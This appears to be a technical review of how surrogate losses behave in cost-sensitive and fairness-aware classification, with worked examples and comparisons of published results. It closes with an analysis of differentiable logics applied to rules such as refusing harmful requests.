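Suppose a loan to someone who defaults costs the bank $\alpha$, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs $1-\alpha$. If an applicant with features $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, lending has an expected cost of $\alpha(1-\rho)$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-\alpha)\rho$. The bank should therefore lend when $\rho>\alpha$. If a default costs four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, $\alpha$ is 0.8.

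Training replaces these costs with smooth losses, $\ell_+(z)$ for people who repay and $\ell_-(z)$ for people who default, where $z$ is the score. The expected loss for one applicant is

$$C(z)=\rho\,\ell_+(z)+(1-\rho)\,\ell_-(z)$$

If both losses are convex, the slope of $C$ at zero shows on which side the minimum lies. A negative slope means that a positive score, and so a loan, has the lower loss. For the right decisions, the slope must be negative when $\rho>\alpha$ and positive when $\rho<\alpha$. Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, proves that convex losses with a derivative at zero achieve this exactly when

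$$\ell_+'(0)<0,\qquad \ell_-'(0)>0,\qquad \alpha\,\ell_+'(0)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_-'(0)=0$$

The logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½ at zero, so the last expression equals $(1-2\alpha)/2$. It is zero only for $\alpha=\tfrac12$, when both errors cost the same. With $\alpha=0.8$, the ideal logistic score is still $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$, which is positive for everyone with a repayment probability above 50%. So the bank would lend to people with probabilities between 50% and 80%, whom it should refuse. Multiplying $\ell_+$ by $1-\alpha$ and $\ell_-$ by $\alpha$ fixes this.

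Engineers also often weight the two classes to make up for a shortage of examples in one of them. Scott points out that weights that work well for this purpose need not match how serious each kind of error really is, so the resulting loss usually fails the test.

The test also requires convexity, because a non-convex function can slope down towards one side at zero and have its lowest value on the other side. This rules out the sigmoid and the ramp. Scott gives an example with two sigmoids whose slopes at zero are −¼ and ¼. The test would give a threshold of 50%, but the ideal minimiser accepts everyone with a probability above about 38%.

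For any loss that is consistent in this sense, Scott also proves the calibration bound

$$\psi\bigl(R(f)-R^*\bigr)\le R_L(f)-R_L^*$$

Here $R$ is the true expected cost, $R_L$ is the expected surrogate loss, and the stars mark their lowest possible values. The function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate. It is increasing and $\psi(0)=0$, so minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the true cost. For a hinge loss with the right weights, $\psi(\epsilon)=\epsilon$, so the excess cost is never larger than the excess surrogate loss.

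### Adding a fairness term

In November 2026, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, extended this theory to training with a fairness penalty. Their objective is an accuracy surrogate minus $\lambda$ times a fairness surrogate:

$$R_L(f)-\lambda\,R_{\bar L}(f)$$

The second term measures how badly the decisions would serve as guesses of each person's group. Subtracting it therefore rewards decisions that reveal little about group membership. If $\pi$ is the share of group A in the population, the version with indicators works out, for the usual choice of costs, as

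$$R(f)+\lambda\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(p_A-p_B)+\text{constant}$$

This formula contains the signed gap, not its absolute value, so the penalty keeps falling after the rates are equal, as the classifier starts to favour group B. The optimum therefore has equal rates only for particular values of $\lambda$, which someone has to find.

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to group A. The ideal classifier for demographic parity accepts this person when

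$$D(x)=\rho(x)-\alpha-\lambda\,\bigl(a(x)-\pi\bigr)>0$$

Song and colleagues call $D$ the fairness-aware discriminant. It raises the threshold for people whose features are typical of group A and lowers it for others. With equal error costs, equally large groups and $\lambda=0.4$, someone whose features imply an 80% chance of being in group A needs a repayment probability above 62%, while someone with a 20% chance needs one above 38%. If the classifier has group membership as an input, the thresholds are 70% for group A and 30% for the other group. For equal opportunity, the correction also grows with $\rho(x)$, because that criterion concerns only people who would repay.

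When does a pair of surrogates lead to these decisions? Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the fairness losses for members of the two groups. Assuming that all four losses are convex and that the combined loss is strictly convex for every applicant, Song and colleagues prove that the following conditions are necessary and sufficient for demographic parity:

$$\ell_+'(0)<\ell_-'(0)$$

$$\ell_+'(0)-\ell_-'(0)=h_A'(0)-h_B'(0)$$

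$$\alpha\,\ell_+'(0)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_-'(0)=\lambda\,\bigl[\pi\,h_A'(0)+(1-\pi)\,h_B'(0)\bigr]$$

Without a fairness term, the first and third conditions reduce to Scott's. The second condition is new and requires the accuracy losses and the fairness losses to have the same difference in slope at zero.

### Why two sound losses can clash

The proof shows what goes wrong otherwise. If the last condition holds, the slope of the combined loss at zero is

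$$(\rho-\alpha)\,\bigl[\ell_+'(0)-\ell_-'(0)\bigr]-\lambda\,(a-\pi)\,\bigl[h_A'(0)-h_B'(0)\bigr]$$

If the two brackets are equal, this is a negative multiple of $D$, and the minimum is on the correct side for everyone. If the second bracket is twice the first, the minimiser behaves as if $\lambda$ were twice as large.

The logistic loss for accuracy and the linear losses $h_A(z)=-(1-\pi)z$ and $h_B(z)=\pi z$ for fairness pass together, because both brackets are −1. Doubling the fairness losses leaves each surrogate sound on its own, but at $\lambda=0.4$ it raises the repayment probability needed to accept an applicant with an 80% chance of being in group A from 62% to 74%. The classifier then refuses such an applicant with a repayment probability of 70%, even though accepting them is the right decision under the true objective.

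This failure only changes which value of $\lambda$ gives which trade-off, so an engineer who tries several values and counts the decisions each time can still find the right trade-off. The condition matters when $\lambda$ has a meaning of its own, for example as an agreed weight on unfairness. A violation of the last condition is more serious, because it moves the threshold for everyone.

The linear losses above are the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues in penalty form. They pass the consistency test even though the constraint left a flexible model with a gap of 20 percentage points on the Adult data, because the theorem concerns the decisions at a fixed $\lambda$. The covariance at the minimum for that $\lambda$ need not be zero when the acceptance rates are equal, and a strict limit on the covariance can amount to choosing the wrong $\lambda$.

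Song and colleagues also prove a calibration bound. For the logistic and linear pair, the excess in the true combined objective is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\bigl(\text{excess in the surrogate objective}\bigr)}$$

A surrogate excess of 0.02 allows a true excess of up to 0.1, and lowering that limit to 0.01 requires a surrogate excess of 0.0002. Even the lower limit constrains fairness only loosely, because it applies to accuracy and fairness combined. With equal groups and $\lambda=0.4$, the gap has a weight of 0.1 in the objective, so a classifier with a true excess of 0.01 and ideal accuracy could have a gap 10 percentage points larger than intended.

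### When the problem has no minimum

A large $\lambda$ can leave the surrogate objective without a minimum. For the logistic and linear pair, the expected loss for one applicant simplifies to

$$C(z)=\log(1+e^{z})-S\,z,\qquad S=\rho-\lambda\,(a-\pi)$$

This has a lower limit only if $S$ is between 0 and 1. Consider an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of being in group A, when the groups are equally large. At $\lambda=0.3$, $S$ is −0.02. As the score falls towards minus infinity, the logarithm approaches zero while the other term, $0.02z$, falls without limit. The optimiser can therefore always improve the objective by making this applicant's score more negative, even after the score is low enough for the bank to refuse the loan.

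If every score could be set independently, this would do no harm, because the runaway score has the correct sign. In a real model, the same parameters determine many people's scores, so pushing one score further can change the decisions about other people.

The largest safe $\lambda$ depends on the most extreme applicant. It is 0.25 for the applicant above, but one with a 1% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of being in group A lowers it to 0.033, so the limit can be very low in data with many near-certain cases. An exponential accuracy loss avoids this problem because it grows faster than the linear fairness term for any $\lambda$.

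### Breaking the conditions on purpose

Song and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with known probabilities. They drew two features from bell curves and restricted them to a square, because the largest safe $\lambda$ would otherwise have been zero; with the restriction, it was 1.18. They then varied $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the fairness cost one at a time, moving each away from the value at which the surrogate matched the true objective. In 20 repetitions with 20,000 examples each, the excess in the true objective was lowest at the matching values and grew with the distance from them. It rose steeply once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.18.

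The result is consistent with the theorem, but the setting was favourable. The model was a weighted sum of the true $\rho(x)$ and $a(x)$, which are unknown in practice, and the ideal decision boundary has exactly this form. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much a mismatch would worsen the results on real data.

They also trained classifiers on 150,000 credit records to predict serious late payment. They wanted to detect the same share of future late payers among people under 25 as among people 25 or older. With a hinge loss and no fairness term, the two shares differed by 12.7 percentage points. At $\lambda=0.9$ the difference was 0.15 points, and the average cost of errors hardly changed. At $\lambda=2$ it was 48.9 points, so an excessive penalty can overshoot badly. The 0.15 figure is too precise for the data, because only about 220 of the late payers were under 25,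 and classifying one of them differently changes the difference by almost half a point.

With a logistic loss, the gap closed at $\lambda=0.4$ instead of 0.9, although two consistent surrogates should have the same ideal decisions at the same $\lambda$. A slope mismatch could explain the difference. With the weights for these error costs, the logistic slopes differ by 0.5 and the hinge slopes by 1. If both versions used the same linear fairness term, the penalty would count double in the logistic version, and $\lambda=0.4$ would act like 0.8 in the hinge version. The limits of a simple model could also have contributed.

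### Bounding the gap from both sides

The bounds of Wu and colleagues apply to the constraint itself instead of a weighted objective. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) sets out the same method. The gap equals the acceptance rate in group A plus the rejection rate in group B, minus 1. A convex overestimate of both indicators gives an upper bound $U$ on the gap, and a concave underestimate gives a lower bound $V$. Upper limits on $U$ and $-V$ are convex constraints.

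For the eight applicants, the hinge pair, $\max(0,1+z)$ and $\min(1,z)$, gave the uninformative value $U=2$. Zhang and colleagues use a calibration argument to tighten such bounds. If $M$ is the largest gap that any classifier could have on the data, their result for the hinge pair simplifies to

$$V+(1-M)\;\le\;p_A-p_B\;\le\;U-(1-M)$$

$M$ is useful on its own. If 51% of male and 48% of female applicants to a college have high grades, a classifier that sees only grades can't have a gap above 3 percentage points. If the tolerance is 5 points, no fairness constraint is needed.

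Lohaus and colleagues objected that the constraints often have no solution. On their 600 artificial points, no linear classifier satisfied both constraints when the allowed gap was the same in each direction and no larger than 1.13. When they allowed no gap in favour of one group, there was no solution even with a limit of up to 1.95 in favour of the other. The true gap cannot exceed 1, so equal limits between 1 and 1.13 would permit every classifier if applied to the true gap, yet the constraints ruled out every linear one.

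The same problem arises on other datasets. At every score, the convex hinge function exceeds the concave one by at least 1, so $U$ exceeds $V$ by at least 2, and the two bounds on the gap are at least $2M$ apart. With equal limits in both directions, the hinge constraints can therefore have a solution only if the limit is at least $M$. Every classifier already meets such a limit, because its gap always lies between $-M$ and $M$. On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues measured $M$ at 0.967, while unconstrained classifiers had gaps between 0.32 and 0.45.

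Still, the hinge functions can help in training. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the limits and reached smaller gaps on two datasets than either of Zafar and colleagues' methods. SearchFair uses the same functions as a penalty and sets the penalty's weight by counting decisions. The fairness of the result doesn't depend on the guarantee in either case.

### All functions, all data, perfect training

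Consistency theorems compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions. A limited model can choose badly even with a consistent loss. Suppose that one number $x$ describes each applicant and the score must be a multiple of it, $z=wx$. Of all applicants, 80% have $x=1$ and repay, and 20% have $x=10$ and default. Any positive $w$ accepts everyone and is wrong in 20% of cases, while any negative $w$ is wrong in 80%. The slope of the average logistic loss at $w=0$ is

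$$0.8\cdot\bigl(-\tfrac12\bigr)+0.2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 10=0.6$$

The slope is positive, so the minimum lies at a negative $w$, and training produces the classifier with an 80% error rate. The calibration bound allows such a large error because even the best multiple of $x$ has a much higher loss than the best unrestricted function.

A more flexible model reduces this problem but needs more data. The theorems concern averages over the population, but training uses a sample, so guarantees for finite samples require a separate argument. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes one that uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. The better the class can fit them, the weaker the guarantee that a low training loss will hold on new data.

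The calibration bound applies to any classifier, including one whose training stopped early, so it partly covers imperfect optimisation. But using the bound requires knowing the lowest possible surrogate loss, $R_L^*$, which depends on the true probabilities. Nobody knows this value for real loan records, so an engineer training a neural network on them can see that the loss has stopped falling, but not how far it is from the minimum.

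## Which choices of surrogate changed the fairness that was measured?

The most direct evidence about surrogates comes from experiments that train the same model with several of them and count its decisions.

In one such experiment, Khatti and colleagues required each group's acceptance rate to be at least a share $\delta$ of the other's:

$$\delta\,p_A\le p_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta\,p_B\le p_A$$

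With $\delta=0.8$, the constraint is the 80% rule. They trained classifiers under a smooth version of it for a range of $\delta$ values, then counted decisions to find the ratio each classifier actually achieved. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers for the Adult data and a linear model for Law School, a dataset from a study of who passes the bar exam.

The classifiers almost reached the requested ratios with the smoothed step but fell well short with the plain sigmoid. When the researchers multiplied the scores by 50 before applying either surrogate, the requested and achieved ratios matched closely for both.

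### Why the plain sigmoid failed

The units of the scores probably explain this result better than the shape of the smoothed step. Both models end in a sigmoid, so they output a probability. If the threshold is the usual 0.5, the score in the constraint is the probability minus 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, the plain sigmoid only rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two groups' smooth rates can then never fall below

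$$\frac{\sigma(-0.5)}{\sigma(0.5)}=e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$$

A classifier that accepts every man and no woman would pass a smooth requirement of 60%.

In the Adult training data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. A classifier that reproduced these labels with full confidence would have smooth rates of 45% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.89. Because this is above 0.8, the smooth version of the 80% rule would not constrain the classifier.

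The smoothed step avoids this problem because, for scores between −0.5 and 0.5, it nearly equals the predicted probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores by 50 fixes the problem for the sigmoid by stretching them to between −25 and 25. It is therefore worth checking what values a surrogate takes over the scores a model can produce.

Bounded outputs may also explain why Khatti and colleagues could limit the ratio with a covariance constraint, although such a constraint had hardly affected the flexible model of Lohaus and colleagues on the Adult data. That model's scores were unbounded, so a few extreme ones could balance the averages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a few extreme values could shift the averages much less.

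Once the scores were scaled, the smoothed step had no visible advantage in fairness over the sigmoid. It was also slower, taking an average of 380 minutes for a run on the Adult dataset, compared with 217 for the sigmoid.

Accuracy on Adult fell modestly, to 81.4% at $\delta=0.8$ and 80.8% at $\delta=0.9$, while predicting a low income for everyone gives 75.6%. The Law School results are less informative because the classifiers reached about 90% and a constant prediction reaches 89.1%. These figures are for training data, but the researchers found similar results on test data.

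The smooth and counted values did not agree for every constraint. The paper also tests a second requirement, equal impact. On Law School, the smooth version was exactly at its limit when the counted version was still 17 percentage points within it, so the surrogate was much stricter than necessary. On Adult, enforcing both requirements at $\delta=0.8$ reduced accuracy to 75.7%, almost the same accuracy as predicting a low income for everyone.

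### Differences and ratios

How a constraint's tolerance is defined also matters. Cotter and colleagues give the example of keeping a classifier's positive rate for men "within ten percent" of its rate for women. If the rate for women is 20%, this could mean a rate for men between 10% and 30%, using additive slack (a limit on the difference between the rates), or between 18% and 22%, using multiplicative slack (a limit on their ratio).

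In both of Khatti and colleagues' datasets, the groups' rates of positive labels differ by 20 percentage points, but the ratio of the rates is 0.78 in Law School (72% against 92%) and 0.36 in Adult (11% against 31%). A classifier that reproduced the labels would narrowly fail the 80% rule on Law School and clearly fail it on Adult. The ratio also depends on which label is counted. For negative labels, it is 0.28 in Law School and 0.78 in Adult, while the difference is still 20 points in both.

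When a surrogate overestimates both groups' acceptance rates by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference between the rates but pushes their ratio towards 1. For the eight applicants, the hinge overestimated both rates by 75 points. Its gap of 50 points was correct, but its ratio was 1.00 to 1.50, or 0.67, while the true ratio was 0.25 to 0.75, or 0.33.

Multiplicative slack can also reward a higher overall error rate. Suppose the error rate in group A may be at most 1.25 times that in group B, and the rates are 10% and 4%. The classifier fails, because the limit for group A is 5%. If both rates rose by 20 percentage points, to 30% and 24%, it would pass. With additive slack this would not help, because the difference would still be 6 points. Either kind of constraint can be satisfied by making the classifier worse for group B alone, so capping the error rates themselves is also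 sensible.

Additive slack has a similar weakness for acceptance rates. Halving rates of 31% and 11% halves the difference, from 20 points to 10, but leaves the ratio unchanged. A limit on the difference can therefore lead a lender to accept very few people, while cutting both rates proportionally does not help meet a limit on the ratio. The ordinary training loss counteracts these shortcuts, but may be too weak to prevent them when most people have the same label.

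### Five surrogates on three datasets

Yao and colleagues compared more surrogates, using demographic parity with additive gaps. They trained linear classifiers on 70% of each dataset, with the surrogate as a penalty, and counted decisions on a test set of 25%. They used the remaining 5% for validation, including to choose the sharpness of what they call the general sigmoid from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the counted gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations, and accuracy in per cent.

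| Surrogate | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | Bank: gap | Bank: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 83.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 91.0 | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 81.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 89.2 | 3.9 ± 2.2 | 63.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 ± 2.5 | 80.8 | 4.3 ± 3.8 | 89.4 | 3.9 ± 2.1 | 62.9 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 80.8 | 3.5 ± 3.7 | 89.1 | 3.3 ± 2.1 | 62.5 |
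| Sigmoid, τ = 1 | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 80.2 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 88.9 | 3.4 ± 1.3 | 62.9 |
| General sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 80.5 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 88.9 | 3.0 ± 1.8 | 62.7 |

Adding any fairness penalty affected the measured fairness far more than the choice of surrogate did. Even the linear surrogate removed two thirds of the gap on Adult and more than four fifths on the other two datasets. This fits the earlier finding that the linear constraint works better with simple models than with flexible ones.

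The surrogates differed most clearly on Adult, where the gap was 6.0 points with the linear surrogate and 2.9 with the general sigmoid. The test set contains about 12,000 people, so sampling error is too small to explain a 3-point difference. Most of the improvement came from using any bounded surrogate, since the ordinary sigmoid already reduced the gap to 3.3 points.

COMPAS provides little evidence for ranking the surrogates because its test set has only about 1,320 people. A classifier with no true gap, which gave half of each group in the population the positive decision, would still show an average gap of about 2.2 points in samples of this size. The surrogates differ by at most 0.9 points. The validation set of about 260 people was even less suited to choosing the sharpness, because gaps measured on it have a standard error of about 6 points.

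The linear surrogate was also slightly more accurate than the general sigmoid on all three datasets. Part of the difference in fairness may therefore come from a different trade-off with accuracy rather than a better surrogate. The same penalty weight has a stronger effect with some surrogates than with others, because the surrogates' values differ in size. Khatti and colleagues found such weights hard to control in their own comparison. On Law School, a stronger penalty did not always make the classifier fairer, whereas tightening a constraint did.

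Yao and colleagues expected bounded surrogates to give more stable results, and on Adult they did. The standard deviation of the gap fell from 2.0 points with the linear surrogate to 1.0 with the general sigmoid, and that of the accuracy from 3.1 to 1.3. On the bank data, however, the gap varied most with the ordinary sigmoid, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For several surrogates on that dataset, the standard deviation exceeds the average gap. Since a gap cannot be negative, this suggests that most runs had small gaps and a few had large ones. An engineer who deploys a single model should consider those few runs as well as the average.

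### Correcting the surrogate during training

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the surrogate gap directly with a method they call balanced surrogates. It multiplies group B's surrogate by a factor $\nu$, chosen so that the smooth gap equals the counted gap for the current model:

$$\tilde p_A-\nu\,\tilde p_B=p_A-p_B\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \nu=\frac{\tilde p_A-(p_A-p_B)}{\tilde p_B}$$

With the plain sigmoid, the eight applicants' smooth rates are 0.56 and 0.44 and the counted gap is 0.50, so $\nu$ is about 0.14. The algorithm trains with this factor, recounts the gap, updates $\nu$, and repeats until $\nu$ settles. If $\nu$ becomes zero or negative, the algorithm resets it to 1 and stops.

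On Adult, this reduced the gap from 6.0 to 5.3 points for the linear surrogate, from 5.2 to 4.1 for the log-sigmoid and from 5.1 to 4.2 for the hinge. But it increased the gap from 3.3 to 3.7 for the ordinary sigmoid and from 2.9 to 3.7 for the general sigmoid. On the other datasets, no average changed by more than 0.6 points. All these changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

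Yao and colleagues suggest that a perfect match on the training data need not reduce the gap in the population. A more basic limitation is that the correction makes the value of the smooth gap right for one model, but training follows the slope. Multiplying group B's surrogate by 0.14 weakens the slope for everyone in that group by the same factor.

They also tested their advice to balance the group sizes, either by removing people from the larger group or by duplicating people in the smaller one. Both methods made the classifiers fairer on test sets left unbalanced, with both the linear surrogate and the general sigmoid, though accuracy sometimes fell.

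### An earlier comparison with neural networks

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, had already proposed a bounded surrogate based on the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\phi(z)=\tanh\bigl(c\,\max(0,z)\bigr)$$

This surrogate is 0 for everyone the classifier rejects and rises towards 1 for those it accepts. With the chosen value of $c=3$, it gives the eight applicants a gap of 0.496, close to the true 0.50. On the artificial data of Lohaus and colleagues, its map of fair and unfair classifiers resembled the true map more closely than the linear and convex-concave maps did.

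This surrogate has no slope below the threshold, so the fairness term can lower an accepted person's score but cannot directly raise a rejected person's score. Rejected people cross the threshold only when a change made for other reasons, or for other people, also raises their scores.

Padh and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, COMPAS, Dutch census and CelebA. At each step, their algorithm searched for a direction that would reduce both the classification loss and the fairness loss. They compared it with three earlier methods: the linear constraint of Zafar and colleagues, a method by Cotter and colleagues, and SearchFair. Their networks generally lost the least accuracy while becoming much fairer. Some earlier methods achieved smaller fairness gaps on Adult and COMPAS, but often by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

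This does not show that the hyperbolic tangent was responsible. Padh and colleagues took the baseline results from Lohaus and colleagues, so the models and optimisers differed as well as the surrogates. To isolate the surrogate's effect, they would have needed to train the same network with the same algorithm and change only $\phi$.

The newer benchmark of neural networks by Kliachkin and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it constrains average losses instead of rates.

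### What sharpness does to the gradient

Padh and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing $c$ as with the sigmoid's $\tau$. A steeper surrogate approximates the count more closely but is almost flat away from the threshold. At a score of 2, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.10 for $\tau=1$ and about $2\times10^{-8}$ for $\tau=10$.

At the threshold, the slope rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The sigmoid always climbs from 0 to 1 in total, so a sharper one concentrates that climb in a narrower range of scores. For an applicant at distance $d$ from the threshold, the slope is largest when the sharpness $\tau$ is about $1.5/d$, which is 0.8 at a distance of 2 and 15 at a distance of 0.1.

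The right scaling factor also depends on whether it multiplies the probability or the raw score (before the final sigmoid). Near a probability of 0.5, a change of 1 in the raw score changes the probability by about a quarter, so the factor of 50 that Khatti and colleagues applied to probabilities corresponds to about 12.5 on the raw score. This may be another reason why they did not find training harder. The scaled sigmoid has a slope of 0.33 at a probability of 0.6, although the slope falls to about $10^{-7}$ at 0.9.

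### When the fit is too close

A surrogate that follows the count very closely can also make a model's fairness fragile, even if the optimiser handles it perfectly. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, trained models with the indicators themselves or close approximations to them. Their exact method adds a variable for each person that can only be 0 or 1, and a solver searches over the combinations. They found that the resulting models could perform poorly on new data because many people had scores close to zero, so small changes in their features could reverse their decisions and break demographic parity.

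An exact constraint depends only on which side of the threshold a score is on. Suppose the training loss is lowest when an applicant's score is −0.5, but parity requires the bank to accept this person. Raising the score just above zero satisfies the constraint, and raising it further only increases the loss. The best solution therefore leaves the score at the threshold or just above it.

Deza and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a model that predicts with a weighted sum of features. With the other weights fixed, the best value for any one weight is either the value that would be best if fairness were ignored or one that puts somebody's score exactly on a threshold. Their formulation also lets the solver count a person on the threshold as accepted or rejected, whichever is better for the objective. The solver can therefore report more fairness than an ordinary decision rule would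 produce from the same scores.

The linear and hinge surrogates make the model less likely to leave people's scores at the threshold, because their values keep changing as a score moves away from it. The same property lets distant scores distort the constraint.

To avoid this problem while keeping a close approximation, Deza and colleagues require parity at several equally spaced thresholds around zero, although the final classifier uses only one. Suppose 50% of group A have scores above 0.5 and nobody else in that group is near the threshold. In group B, 30% have scores above 0.5 and another 20% have scores of 0.01. The classifier accepts half of each group, but if every score fell by 0.02, it would accept 50% of group A and only 30% of group B. An extra threshold at 0.1 reveals this 20-point gap during training. To satisfy the constraint at both thresholds, training has to move the scores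 of people in group B further from the boundary or change other decisions.

With the extra thresholds, their convex approximation performed better on new data than the linear and hinge surrogates. But the classification datasets had only 2,000 people from Adult and 1,000 from CelebA, and only half of each was used for training. The exact method was too slow even for these datasets, because problems with more than about 100 people remained very hard to solve.

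Sample size may explain why Khatti and colleagues did not have the same difficulty. They trained on about 26,000 people from the Adult dataset with sharply scaled surrogates, and their test and training results were similar. With so many people, those who cross the threshold in one direction are more likely to be offset by others who cross it in the other. An engineer can check for the problem in either case by shifting the threshold slightly and counting the decisions again.

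## What happens when a logical rule is turned into a loss?

Some requirements, such as "If the request is harmful, refuse", have to hold in every case. On any given request, a model either obeys this rule or breaks it, so the rule, like a rate, has no slope for training to follow. A differentiable logic translates such rules into functions with gradients. Many differentiable logics borrow from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

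Suppose that, for each request, a network outputs $a$, its estimate of the probability that the request is harmful, and $b$, the probability that it refuses. In ordinary logic, the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse" is false only when the request is harmful and the model answers it ($a=1$, $b=0$). A fuzzy implication agrees with ordinary logic when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and also assigns a degree of truth to the rule for values in between. The loss is then 1 minus the degree of truth, or the negative logarithm of the degree of truth.

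### Three versions of "if"

There are many ways to fill in the values. For $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, three common ones give:

| Version | Degree of truth | Value | Push to lower a | Push to raise b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

For the Reichenbach implication, the derivative has size $1-b$ for the premise $a$ (the harm estimate) and $a$ for the conclusion $b$ (refusal), so training here pushes almost twice as hard on lowering the harm estimate as on making the model refuse. At $a=0$ the rule is fully true whatever the model does, so a model can satisfy it by no longer recognising harm.

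The Łukasiewicz loss pushes equally on both probabilities, but training changes the raw scores behind them. If each probability is the sigmoid of a score, the pushes on the scores are multiplied by $a(1-a)=0.25$ and $b(1-b)=0.09$. The push to lower $a$ is then almost 3 times as strong as the push on $b$ under Łukasiewicz, and 5 times as strong under Reichenbach.

The Gödel version never corrects $a$. If the network wrongly gives a harmless request a harm estimate of 0.6, training causes over-refusal by raising the refusal probability until it also reaches 0.6.

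All of this matters only if training can change $a$. If the premise comes from a human label or a separate, frozen classifier, every version can only raise $b$.

### Semantic loss and DL2

Xu, Zhang and colleagues start from probabilities instead of degrees of truth in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). They treat each output $p_i$ as an independent coin flip and calculate the probability that the flips satisfy the rule $\alpha$. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

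$$-\log\sum_{x\models\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over every combination $x$ of true and false that the rule allows. The harm rule allows three combinations, with a total probability of

$$(1-a)(1-b)+(1-a)\,b+ab=1-a+ab$$

This is the Reichenbach formula, so semantic loss has the same bias towards lowering $a$.

Semantic loss depends only on which combinations a rule allows, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form does not change it. Fuzzy logics generally lack this property. In the product logic, to which Reichenbach's implication belongs, "refuse or refuse" has a truth of $1-0.5^2=0.75$ at $b=0.5$, although it means the same as "refuse". The disadvantage of semantic loss is the computation it requires, because $n$ outputs have $2^n$ combinations. Xu and colleagues avoid listing them all by compiling the rule into a circuit, but for some rules the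 circuit is itself hard to build.

"A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge" tested semantic loss on a network that had to mark the shortest path through a small grid. Adding the loss raised the share of test outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. In a task about ranking types of sushi, valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. These are large improvements, but about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke a rule that has no exceptions.

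DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) builds rules from comparisons. As *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) explains, a loss of 0 means fully true, and $x\le y$ has the loss $\max(x-y,0)$. "And" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them. With thresholds of 0.5, the harm rule becomes "$a\le0.5$ or $b\ge0.5$", with the loss

$$\max(a-0.5,\,0)\cdot\max(0.5-b,\,0)$$

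At $a=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, this loss is $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. The push on each output equals the other output's distance from its threshold, so it is 0.4 on $a$ and 0.2 on $b$. DL2 therefore pushes harder on whichever output is closer to satisfying the rule. If the network is unsure whether a request is harmful but sure to answer it, DL2 pushes harder on the harm estimate.

### When lowering the premise is correct

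Lowering the premise is sometimes right. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, consider the rule "all ravens are black" and a network that reports a raven that is not black. Non-black things that are not ravens far outnumber ravens, so the network is more likely to be wrong about "raven" than about "not black". By the same reasoning, if nearly all requests are harmless, a flagged request that the model is inclined to answer is probably a false alarm. This argument is weaker for safety training, where developers can include as many harmful requests as they like and missing one may do far more harm than a false alarm.

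The same researchers measured these pushes in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images, plus rules such as "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit". They counted a push as correct if it raised the truth value of a true conclusion or lowered that of a false premise.

| Version | Digit accuracy | Share of push on the conclusion | Correct pushes on the conclusion | Correct pushes on the premise |
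|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.2% | – | – | – |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | – |

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because two random images are both zeros only about 1% of the time, and always lowering that premise would therefore be right in about 99% of cases. Van Krieken and colleagues say that only a figure above 99% clearly beats guessing.

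They conclude from Gödel's poor result that training needs a gradient on the premise, since this is the only difference between Gödel's derivatives and Łukasiewicz's. But their loss uses the logarithm of the truth value, which divides each derivative by that value. When the premise has truth value $a=0.5$ and the conclusion $b=0.1$, the gradient on the conclusion is 10 for Gödel and only 1.7 for Łukasiewicz. Gödel's mistaken updates were therefore also larger, which may explain part of the difference in results.

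### How often did the networks obey the rule?

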